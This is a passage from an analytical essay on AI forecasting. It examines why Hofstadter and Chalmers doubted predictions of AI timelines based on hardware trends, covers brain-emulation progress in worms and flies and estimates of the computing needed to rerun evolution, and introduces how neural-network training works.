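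Most of the others were sceptical too. The blog *Science Fiction Biology* counted only three of the ten as expecting a singularity within 70 years. Gordon Moore doubted that it would happen any time soon, though he admitted that he did not know why. The psychologist Steven Pinker came closest to the objection about hardware when he said processing power is not "pixie dust".

Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) interviewed Hofstadter in September 2007 for an Israeli online magazine and published the English version, *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*, the following June. They asked him whether hardware would be able to run a human mind in the foreseeable future. He guessed "Centuries, at least", but immediately added that he did not know and was no futurologist.

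The magazine asked Hofstadter about the singularity, and the interviewers asked about Kurzweil's hope of copying people's minds into computers, so neither answer strictly gives a date for human-level AI. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder only that he supposed AI in general would come eventually and that it was still very far off. In 2023, however, he recalled having expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, so he seems to have expected a similar timescale for all three.

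### From deep minds to distant dates

Hofstadter did not set out his argument in steps, but his statements suggest the following one:

1. A mind depends on a deep and complex organisation that people do not yet understand.
2. A faster processor runs a program sooner but does not supply that organisation.
3. People therefore have to discover the organisation through research, and Moore's law does not set the pace of that research.
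4. The organisation is so complex that the research will take centuries.

In a 2002 essay about a program that composed music, Hofstadter described brains as very complex machines and wrote that he could imagine thought in silicon as easily as in carbon, so he did not mean "supernatural" by "deep". He expected real AI to arrive once machines had the same degree of complexity as people and the same overall kind of mental architecture, but he did not expect full human intelligence from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

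If he was right about that, the price of computing is a poor guide to when AI will arrive. A laboratory given a computer a million times faster in 2008 could have run its existing models of thought a million times faster, but it would still have had the same models. The extra speed would have helped only if it made better models easier to find, and Hofstadter gave no reason to think that it would or would not.

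The claim that the research will take centuries needs more support. To estimate a date from the problem's complexity, a forecaster has to know how much is left to discover and how fast people are discovering it. The mathematician Jack Schwartz reportedly put human-like AI at least a hundred Nobel prizes away, but nobody knows how many years that many discoveries would take. Hofstadter did not measure how quickly people were coming to understand the mind, and AI Impacts found the same gap in Kurzweil's neuroscience forecast.

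Two other scientists in the same issue of the magazine were willing to guess. Gerry Rubin directed Janelia Farm, a research centre that was mapping the fruit fly's brain. *Science Fiction Biology* quotes him as calling the fly's brain a 20-year problem and saying that solving it would bring researchers a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a constant pace, understanding the human mind would take a century, half of Hofstadter's couple of centuries.

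Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had earlier replied to Lanier, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that a general AI would need to recognise objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand other people like an eight-year-old. He thought that growing computer power had made many problems easier but that AI also needed fundamental breakthroughs. He wrote that building a machine with all four abilities might take 10 years or 100. Brooks agreed with Hofstadter that hardware was not enough, but Hofstadter expected a long delay. Brooks's wide range follows better from their shared argument, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, and it may come early.

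### Copying a brain that nobody understands

If engineers could copy a brain exactly, they might not need to understand it. Hofstadter described Kurzweil's version of this idea to Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder. Trillions of tiny robots would travel through the blood vessels in a person's brain and report how its cells are wired together. Engineers would feed the resulting table of connections into a program that simulates firing neurons, and the person's mind would run on a computer. Hofstadter found it ironic that the plan "totally bypasses the need for cognitive science or AI". The engineers would copy the mind's deep organisation without knowing what it was.

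Such a copy would need much less understanding than the region-by-region modelling that Kurzweil had defended against Lanier.

Hofstadter could not easily deny that a mind could in principle be copied, because he believed that a self is a pattern and that the same pattern can exist in different materials. He had written a story, "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", in which a huge book records a brain and a person does the processing by hand.

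In the interview, Hofstadter objected instead that a copied mind would go crazy on its own, because minds need a complex world and the company of other minds. He acknowledged Kurzweil's answer, virtual worlds full of other copies, but found that future repugnant. None of this shows that copying would take centuries. How long it takes depends on how fast brain scanning improves and how much detail a simulated neuron needs, and a mind's depth directly affects neither.

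### The wish for AI to stay far away

Hofstadter said openly that he did not want AI to succeed soon. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he would have been extremely upset if researchers had come close to human intelligence within thirty years, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep. He named Einstein, Chopin and Ella Fitzgerald among the people whose depth he admired, and hated the thought that the rigid computers of the day could even approximate that depth. He preferred to live in a world where computers were "still very very stupid". He saw his apparent pessimism about AI as optimism about people, and thought Kurzweil's optimism about AI implied a low opinion of the human mind.

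Hofstadter thought Kurzweil's fear of death had clouded his scientific judgement. The same criticism applies equally to Hofstadter, who had said how much it would hurt him to find out that minds were simple. A wish is not evidence about how complex minds are or when AI will arrive, so anyone who discounts Kurzweil's dates because he hoped to live forever should also discount Hofstadter's estimate that AI would take centuries.

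Hofstadter also had some evidence that did not depend on his wishes. He told his interviewers how much he enjoyed laughing at the inflexibility of the models he and his students had built. Like Lanier's failed search for software that would not break, building these models gave him first-hand experience of how hard the problem was. Their inflexibility showed that one approach to AI was far from its goal in 2007, but much less about approaches his group was not trying.

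### Chess and Chopin

A prediction about chess had already tested Hofstadter's view of the mind. Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he listed ten questions and speculations about AI, including whether any chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He answered no, because he expected that a program that good would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess.

Hofstadter's doubt drew on the work of his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion who had written about how experts differ from programs. An expert quickly recognises the kind of position on the board and the kind of strategy it calls for. The programs of the 1970s instead searched enormous numbers of possible moves and played only about as well as a good amateur. Hearst argued that programs would never match the best players without a general ability to see patterns and recognise abstract concepts.

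Deep Blue then beat Kasparov in 1997, still mainly by searching, and Hofstadter later admitted that he had been "dead wrong".

This is strong evidence against part of his argument. In chess, faster hardware had raised a fairly simple method to a level that he thought only general intelligence could reach. Engineers won without discovering how Kasparov thought. But even in chess, speed was not the only way to progress. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's playing strength on a personal computer from 1994, though nobody had written software that good at the time.

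Hofstadter changed his view of chess but not of the mind. In the 2002 essay he wrote that Deep Blue had shown chess to be more mechanical than people had realised, just as earlier computers had shown calculation to be. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him as saying that Deep Blue's victory does not reveal anything about how people play chess.

His answer makes sense for someone who, like him, studies AI to explain human thought. It does not help much with forecasting, because forecasters want to know what machines will be able to do, whether or not they do it as humans would. It may also make his claim about depth impossible to test. If every task a machine masters is afterwards judged mechanical, no achievement by a machine can show that minds are simpler than he thought.

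Hofstadter was deeply troubled when he played an imitation of Chopin on his piano that had been composed by EMI, a program that wrote music in the styles of famous composers. At a lecture he later gave at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI. In an informal vote, many of the teachers there took EMI's piece for the real Chopin. A vote on two pieces does not show that EMI composed as well as Chopin. But Hofstadter had been able to see chess as a mechanical game, whereas music was close to what he valued most in people.

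In May 2014 Hofstadter told about twenty AI engineers at Google that he was "terrified". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a former doctoral student of his who was in the room, later reported that the engineers were mystified. Hofstadter worried less that AI might become dangerous than that intelligence and creativity might prove too easy to produce, and turn out to be what he called a "bag of tricks". He still strongly doubted the singularity, but he had begun to think that Kurzweil and his allies might be right.

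### What he said in 2023 and 2025

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind in a podcast interview in June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He traced his old view to about 1960, when he first learned how computers worked. The slightest typing error ruined a program, and a program that ran did exactly what its author had written, which was often not what the author wanted. Lanier had complained of the same brittleness. AI seemed to Hofstadter the art of making such rigid systems behave fluidly, and he assumed that this would take hundreds of years.

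Then programs did one thing after another that he had thought they could not do. They beat champions at chess and later at Go, translated between languages, answered difficult questions in ordinary prose and wrote poetry. Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. Asked what he meant by "soon", he replied that part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea.

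The design of language models especially surprised Hofstadter. They are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, from input to output. He had built his theory of the self on loops. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he argued that an "I" arises when a brain that represents the world also comes to represent itself. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals go only one way, and he concluded that he had been naive.

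He may have been too hard on his own theory. A language model does compute each new word, or piece of a word, in a single forward pass. But the software then adds that word to the text and runs the model again, so everything the model has written influences what it writes next. A person who writes down a thought, reads it and carries on from there does something similar. This loop is much simpler than the ones Hofstadter had described, but it means that a model writing a long answer is not working in one direction only.

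Most importantly, the new systems made him feel that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. In 2008 he had expected no singularity for centuries because intelligence was so complex. Without that reason, he had no grounds for expecting such a long delay.

Two years later, Hofstadter still held his new view. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked him whether an explosion of intelligence was approaching. Hofstadter called it "very possible" but said he could not give a time frame. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator.

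He also told Horgan about an essay he wrote around 1993, titled "Who will be we, in 2493?". In it he asked whether intelligent machines that replace us would count as "us", as our descendants would. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether it should be 2033, just eight years away.

These years come from titles rather than forecasts, and Hofstadter attached no probabilities to them. Still, he had brought the year forward by four centuries well before he told the magazine in 2008 that he doubted a singularity would come within two centuries. His reversal in 2023 was therefore less sudden than his published statements suggest. It is also hard to dismiss as wishful thinking, since he hated the conclusion and said that he thought about it every day. But fear can distort judgement too, and how quickly he changed his mind does not show how quickly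 AI is advancing.

### Which part of the argument failed

Hofstadter gave up the premise that minds are enormously complex, but the success of language models does not clearly show that this premise was the mistaken one. Engineers can describe the layout of a language model briefly, but training sets billions of numbers inside it, and researchers understand only part of what those numbers do. Perhaps the organisation of a mind is simpler than Hofstadter thought. Or perhaps it is as complex as he thought, and training can build something comparable without anyone first discovering how a mind works. In that case, his mistake was to assume that people have to understand a mind before they can produce one.

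Either explanation removes the support for a delay of centuries, but the second premise, that cheap brain-level computing leads to human-level AI, remains unjustified. A faster processor does not supply a program's organisation, whether simple or complex. People had to invent the networks and training methods and collect the text, and nobody in 1998 or 2008 could have predicted from the price of processors when they would manage it.

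Mitchell, who had never shared Hofstadter's fear of the singularity, made the same point on a podcast in November 2022. She said that Kurzweil's arguments were all about hardware, and that neither software nor our knowledge of how intelligence works had been growing exponentially as hardware had. Hofstadter's new timescales of five or twenty years are consistent with this, because he came to fear these much earlier dates after seeing what programs could do, rather than by projecting the growth of computing power as Moravec and Kurzweil did.

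## Why did Chalmers reject hardware extrapolation and still expect AI this century?

David Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. Like Hofstadter, he came to distrust forecasts based on growth in computing power. But while Hofstadter said in 2008 that a singularity was probably centuries away, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100.

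### The passage on hardware

Chalmers criticised the hardware argument in only a few sentences of a long paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). While listing other people's predictions, he noted that some relied on extrapolating hardware trends, such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021. Chalmers answered that the history of AI suggests that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". He wrote that people have to find the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. He concluded that hardware extrapolation is "not a good guide here".

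Chalmers added in a footnote that Yudkowsky had since marked the article obsolete and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware. Chalmers also dismissed Kurzweil's date of 2030, which depended on when people would be able to simulate an entire brain, because he had the impression that most neuroscientists found such estimates too optimistic.

Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but his credence (his degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that it would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". He therefore placed most of the probability for this century between 2040 and 2100.

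The only evidence Chalmers offered for a software bottleneck was the history of AI. Later in the paper, he described how the pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed, even though many of the predictions had seemed reasonable. He did not discuss Moravec's explanation that weak hardware caused the same disappointments. Failures on slow machines cannot show whether researchers lacked better programs or better machines. A better test is a problem for which machines have been fast enough for decades, such as simulating small brains.

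### Why a faster mind is not a smarter one

Chalmers also assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent. He did not count a system as more intelligent if it became faster and nothing else relevant about it changed. For example, a chess program that looks two moves ahead and plays like a beginner would choose the same moves on a processor a thousand times faster, only in less time.

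In practice, programmers would let a chess program use the extra speed to search further ahead, and it would play better, as Deep Blue did. That is consistent with the assumption, because searching further is a relevant change. But it means the value of a faster processor depends on whether the program can make good use of more steps. Chess programs could, but nobody in 2010 knew of a program that would have reached human-level intelligence given only more time.

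The same distinction separates an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, from what Chalmers called a speed explosion, in which they only design faster ones. Yudkowsky had described a speed explosion in 1996. If human-level AIs need two years to double computing speed, the next doubling takes them one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. This process starts only once human-level AI exists, so it cannot explain how people will build the first one. Chalmers expected fast hardware to matter after that point because it would shorten every later step.

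### A different argument for AI

Chalmers rejected the hardware argument but had other reasons to expect AI. Rejecting the argument left the question of AI open, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who predicts rain because her knee aches has a poor reason, but the weather map may also show rain coming.

Chalmers also defended a weaker conclusion than Moravec or Kurzweil had. He did not try to predict the decade in which AI would arrive, so he did not need a trend line. He argued that there will be human-level AI "before long", which he defined as within centuries, unless what he called a defeater, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research, prevents people from using their abilities to build it.

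Chalmers still needed a reason to think that people will find the missing software. His two main arguments start from the fact that human intelligence already exists. Engineers could copy the human brain or repeat the kind of process that produced it, and neither method requires them to understand intelligence first.

### Copying the brain

The argument from brain emulation, meaning a simulation of a brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour, has three premises in Chalmers's paper:

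1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the mind is not a computer, because people can see truths that a rule-bound machine cannot. They relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Chalmers thought their arguments failed, but he also replied that the brain could be a machine in his sense without being a computer. Penrose attributes thought to unusual quantum processes in the brain, and if he is right, engineers might build devices that use the same processes. AI would then still be possible, but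 forecasters such as Moravec could not use the price of ordinary processors to predict when it would arrive.

A stronger objection to the first premise is that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. Chalmers takes seriously the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence that nonphysical processes change behaviour in ways that nobody could emulate. He did not regard the matter as entirely settled.

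The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected to the third premise, arguing that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers disagreed, but he avoided the dispute by defining intelligence through behaviour. This definition seems right for a forecast of what machines will be able to do, because a machine that does first-rate science will change the world whether or not it understands anything.

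The timing depends on the second premise, and his 2010 defence of it was thin. He argued that people can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as they like, and that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. This makes emulation look possible but gives little indication of how long it will take.

Chalmers was more specific in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he answered 26 commentaries on his earlier paper. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would have very good simulations of individual cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and for the brain's overall organisation, and a century after that for the body and its surroundings.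 He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

On those conservative assumptions, emulation would arrive around 2300. That fits his claim about centuries, but it cannot support his credence of over one-half that AI will arrive by 2100. For that, he needed either much faster progress in neuroscience or another route to AI.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a machine more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that "brute force physical emulation" could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that people could develop the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. Two other commentators worried that AI would lack a body or a culture, much as Hofstadter had worried that a copied mind would go mad alone. Chalmers answered that engineers could simulate bodies and cultures too, though this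 would require more computation.

### Does the brain get harder to understand?

In October 2011, Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, criticized Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. He wrote the article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered each of these unlikely by 2045.

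Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil expected neuroscience to accelerate because each discovery gives scientists better tools for the next. Allen and Greaves thought the reverse was happening, because each answer reveals more variation to explain and so requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces a passage in which they added that evolution had "precisely shaped" every structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer.

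Allen and Greaves challenged the idea of copying a brain without understanding it. They compared the task to simulating a bird's flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their point that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy "isn't sufficient", because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a map of a brain's connections does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with use.

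Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. He repeated his point against Lanier that the genome is small, and concluded that most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. In the cerebellum, for instance, one small arrangement of a few types of neuron occurs billions of times. Once scientists understand that arrangement, they do not have to work it out again for each copy.

He was right that the brain cannot contain billions of independently designed parts, and an engineer who wants a general theory of the brain can use the repetition in its structure. But the genome limits only the instructions for growing a brain. An adult's knowledge is stored in connections shaped by experience, so an engineer who wants to copy a working brain still has to measure those connections.

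The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who worked at Allen's institute, expressed the brake mathematically. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, he estimated how long scientists would need to work out all the interactions among the parts of a system if their methods improved at the pace of Moore's law. For the two million neurons of one visual cortex, his estimate was about ten million years. But Koch also suggested that the work could take less time if biological systems are organized into modules, as engineers organize the parts of electronic circuits.

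Dividing a system into modules can greatly reduce the number of interactions to understand. Among 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form 100 modules of ten, and each module acts on the others only as a unit, there are 4,500 pairs inside modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, or 9,450 in all. How hard the brain is to understand therefore depends on how modular it is, which neither Allen nor Kurzweil had measured. AI Impacts criticised Allen, as it had Kurzweil, for giving no numbers for the rate of progress or the distance left.

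### Forty years with a map of a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the biologists cut worms into extremely thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons from print to print with coloured pens. The work took 15 years. The map combines slices from five animals and has about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions at which one neuron releases a substance that acts on another.

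Computers have long been fast enough to simulate this worm. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, its 302 neurons need about 0.3 MIPS, less than a good late-1980s workstation provided. That rate may be far too low for a realistic neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues confirm that an ordinary modern computer has more than enough power for the simulation. If public wiring data and cheap machines had been enough, somebody would have emulated the worm decades ago.

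Scientists have tried to simulate a nematode's brain for more than 25 years, as Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that crawls. Its neurons drove its muscles, but its body sent no sensory signals back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers introduced in 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles, and its worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But it cannot learn, whereas real worms learn which smells and temperatures to avoid.

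Researchers lack the measurements they need to simulate the worm accurately. The BAAIWorm team could check its neuron models against direct electrical recordings from only five representative neurons, and inferred the settings of the others. Two worms with the same genes can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. In one experiment, researchers stimulated neurons and recorded the response across 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicts, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act far from any synapse. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, and no simulation includes them.

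This history supports Allen and Greaves quite well. The 1986 map seemed to be nearly everything a simulator would need, but later work kept finding things it left out. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), neuroscientists still propose the worm as the test case for a "first actual attempt" at a complete model built from the molecules up.

But the tools have improved a great deal, as Kurzweil predicted. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scientists can record about a hundred times as much neural activity at once as they could in 2008. They also estimate that, after adjusting for inflation, reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 in the worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. If those figures are comparable, the cost has halved about every five years since 1986. Computing improved much faster, since doubling every two years over the same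 39 years multiplies its power by more than 700,000. Processor prices were therefore the wrong basis for predicting when brain emulation would arrive.

### The fly and the human brain

The fruit fly is the largest animal for which scientists have a complete wiring map of an adult brain. They finished mapping a female's brain in 2024. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's brain and nerve cord in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Google made the map with the Janelia research centre and other partners. The map has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

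In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a simulation of a female fly's brain to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model of 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. If no more signals arrive, the total gradually fades. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form a memory because its connection strengths never change.

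A simple rule and a wiring map can produce recognisable behaviour, which is encouraging for emulation and more than Allen's comparison with the bird would suggest. But such demonstrations are easy to overinterpret. After the male map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Patrick Mineault (2026) looked at the code, found that most of them did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." The programmer of a fly that played a rhythm game said it had learned one track and could not play others.

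A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the female fly's. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation, that photographing even a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, and checking the computer's tracing by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. AI has since made the checking much cheaper.

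The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion. A newer method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see synapses, might reduce this to about $4 billion. The essay used an AI model for many of its calculations.

Running the copy would be the easier part. The essay estimates that emulating one human brain in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold all the connections in memory. It also estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for about 2,000 emulated people at 20,000 chips each. If these estimates are even roughly right, the hardware to emulate a human brain already exists, but nobody has yet done it. Sandberg had summarised the critics' objection as having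 amazing hardware without knowing how to run an AI on it, and brain emulation is in a similar position in 2026.

However, Chalmers's division into hardware and software leaves out data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier to brain emulation as "not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data. A programmer can write the equations for a model neuron in an afternoon. To set the numbers in those equations for a particular brain, scientists must slice, stain and photograph its tissue, and nobody yet knows which details of the tissue matter. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are especially hard to find, because the methods that show a synapse clearly also destroy it, so scientists cannot look at the same one twice.

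The essay predicts artificial general intelligence within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, with emulation unlikely to come first. The evidence from the worm and the fly supports this. AI that traces neurons through photographs is already speeding up brain mapping, so AI may well lead to emulation rather than the other way round. This would not refute Chalmers's argument that human-level AI is possible, but it would mean that the emulation route he describes was not needed to get there.

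### Repeating evolution

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, before long. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

Evolution produced intelligence without a plan or understanding. Animals varied, those with slightly more useful nervous systems left more offspring, and the improvements added up. A programmer who imitates this needs a test for better performance, but she doesn't need to know how to achieve it. Chalmers added that people should be much faster than evolution because they can use foresight.

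Lanier had complained that evolutionary programs get stuck, and Kurzweil agreed. Chalmers's argument does not depend on the programs of 2000 or 2010, because natural evolution produced human beings despite any tendency to get stuck. But evolution took a vast number of animals and a very long time, and a programmer would need enough computation to run an equivalent search.

Simulating the brains of all insects through 500 million years of evolution would take roughly 10^43 operations. Biologists often put the number of living insects at about 10^19. If each has about 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, together they have 10^24. The estimate assumes that each neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, Moravec's figure again, and that a population of this size has existed for the whole period, or 1.6 × 10^16 seconds. The 40 million H100-equivalents could do about 10^29 operations a year at the speed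 suitable for brain simulation, so they would need on the order of 200 trillion years.

For computers to finish the simulation in one year, their power would have to double about 47 times. At one doubling every two years, that would take 95 years, or until about 2120, and there is no guarantee that the trend will last that long. The estimate also leaves out every animal except insects, as well as the animals' bodies and the environment in which they competed. A more realistic model of each neuron could multiply the computing power needed by another thousand, which would take ten more doublings, or twenty years.

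An artificial search could also use much less computation than natural evolution did. Natural selection favored wings, camouflage and resistance to disease, and most insects contributed nothing to the evolution of intelligence. A programmer could select for problem-solving alone and start from networks that already learn. Chalmers pointed out that people need not reproduce the whole history, only some process that is similar in the relevant respects. He is surely right, but nobody knows how much computation this would save. It would have to reduce the total by a factor of about 10^14 for the chips of 2026 to complete the search within a year.

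The calculation also shows a tension in Chalmers's position. Of the routes to AI, evolutionary search is the one where computing power most directly replaces insight, because a programmer who cannot design a mind can test more candidates instead. Anyone who expects AI to come this way has a reason to care about the price of computation, even if that price can't be used to predict when AI will arrive.

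### Observers exist only where evolution succeeded

In their contribution to the 2012 symposium, Shulman and Bostrom questioned whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. As Chalmers summarises their point, intelligence may be extraordinarily hard to evolve and may have appeared only a few times in the universe. Even then, any beings able to consider the question would live on a planet where it had evolved.

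In a hypothetical universe with 10^20 habitable planets, if evolution is easy and produces intelligence on one planet in ten, 10^19 planets have intelligent life. If it is hard and succeeds on one planet in 10^18, a hundred do. In both cases, every observer sees that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. But in the hard case, a programmer who reran evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, even with enough computing power to simulate an entire planet.

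This weakens the argument that people can produce intelligence because evolution did. One response is to give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, a principle philosophers call the self-indication assumption. In the example, it would multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10^17. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the principle, but it is controversial because it lets people become nearly certain about the universe just by noticing that they exist.

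Evidence from other animals is less controversial. Octopuses solve problems well, and their intelligence evolved separately from that of mammals. Human observers would have existed whether or not octopuses became intelligent, so the selection effect does not explain octopus intelligence. This suggests that the evolution of a fairly intelligent animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extremely unlikely. It leaves open whether earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, or the later step to human intelligence, were much less likely. Only the later step is a serious worry for someone who wants to rerun evolution on a computer, because the programmer can supply the early ones.

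In the reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" because of doubts about complexity and observers, and made emulation his main argument. He noted that one sound argument is enough to establish that AI will come. Emulation, however, has since turned out to depend on slow and expensive laboratory work.

### What supported "this century"

Neither argument gives much support to Chalmers's credence of over one-half in AI by 2100. His own cautious schedule for emulation runs to about 2300, and there is no schedule for repeating evolution. He presented the credence as a personal judgement, and seems to have based it on several possible routes together. He also listed direct programming, which he doubted would work, and machine learning, in which people write a system that improves through exposure to the right environment. He said that if AI is possible at all, a learning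 or evolutionary process should be able to produce it.

If three independent routes to AI each had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding by 2100, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 58 per cent. Chalmers did not give separate numbers, and the routes are not really independent, since a war or a ban would block them all. Still, this is why someone can reasonably doubt every plan for building AI and expect that AI will probably be built.

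Chalmers's doubts about the near future were weaker than Hofstadter's and easier to revise. In his 2012 reply, he granted that the gap between existing programs and human-level AI cast doubt on predictions that it would arrive within years, and "perhaps" on predictions that it would arrive within decades. By 2023 language models had narrowed that gap. In an essay that year on whether such models could be conscious, he wrote that serious candidates for machine consciousness might well exist within a decade, even if human-level general intelligence did not. He gave no date for human-level general intelligence, but he now treated its arrival by the early 2030s as an open question. In 2010 he had written that he would be surprised to see it before 2040. The language models came from machine learning, the route to AI he had given the least attention.

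## Did machine learning let hardware produce the software?

In machine learning, people write a procedure that improves a program, and a computer runs the procedure until the program is good. The finished program can have skills that nobody wrote into it or would have known how to write. Lanier, Hofstadter and Chalmers doubted that good hardware leads to good software. The best reply to them is that it does if faster computers find better programs this way.

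### How training turns computation into a program

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by some parameters, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces an answer. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. In training, the network answers an example, and a formula measures the error, or "loss". The computer works out whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats these steps over and over.

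A network with one parameter, w, is enough to show this. Suppose it multiplies its input by w and should learn to output 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, so the error is 4 and the squared error is 16. At that point, the squared error falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in w. Raising w by a twentieth of that, 0.8, brings it to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3, a value that no programmer specified.

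A language model learns from text in the same way. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Anything that helps to predict the next token lowers the loss, so training can build spelling, grammar, facts and the steps of an argument into the parameters.

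Finding the right direction for billions of parameters by nudging them one at a time would be hopeless, because the whole network would have to run again for each one. Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, works backwards from the loss and finds every direction in one sweep, for about twice the computation of producing the answer. For a network with 70 billion parameters, that reduces the computation by a factor of 35 billion. Computing power would have to double 35 times to make up the difference, which would take 70 years at one doubling every two years.

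Training also succeeded where the evolutionary programs that Lanier criticised had stalled, because backpropagation provides information about which changes will help, and those programs had none. But people had to find the backpropagation algorithm before hardware could use it to produce more software.

### The image network of 2012

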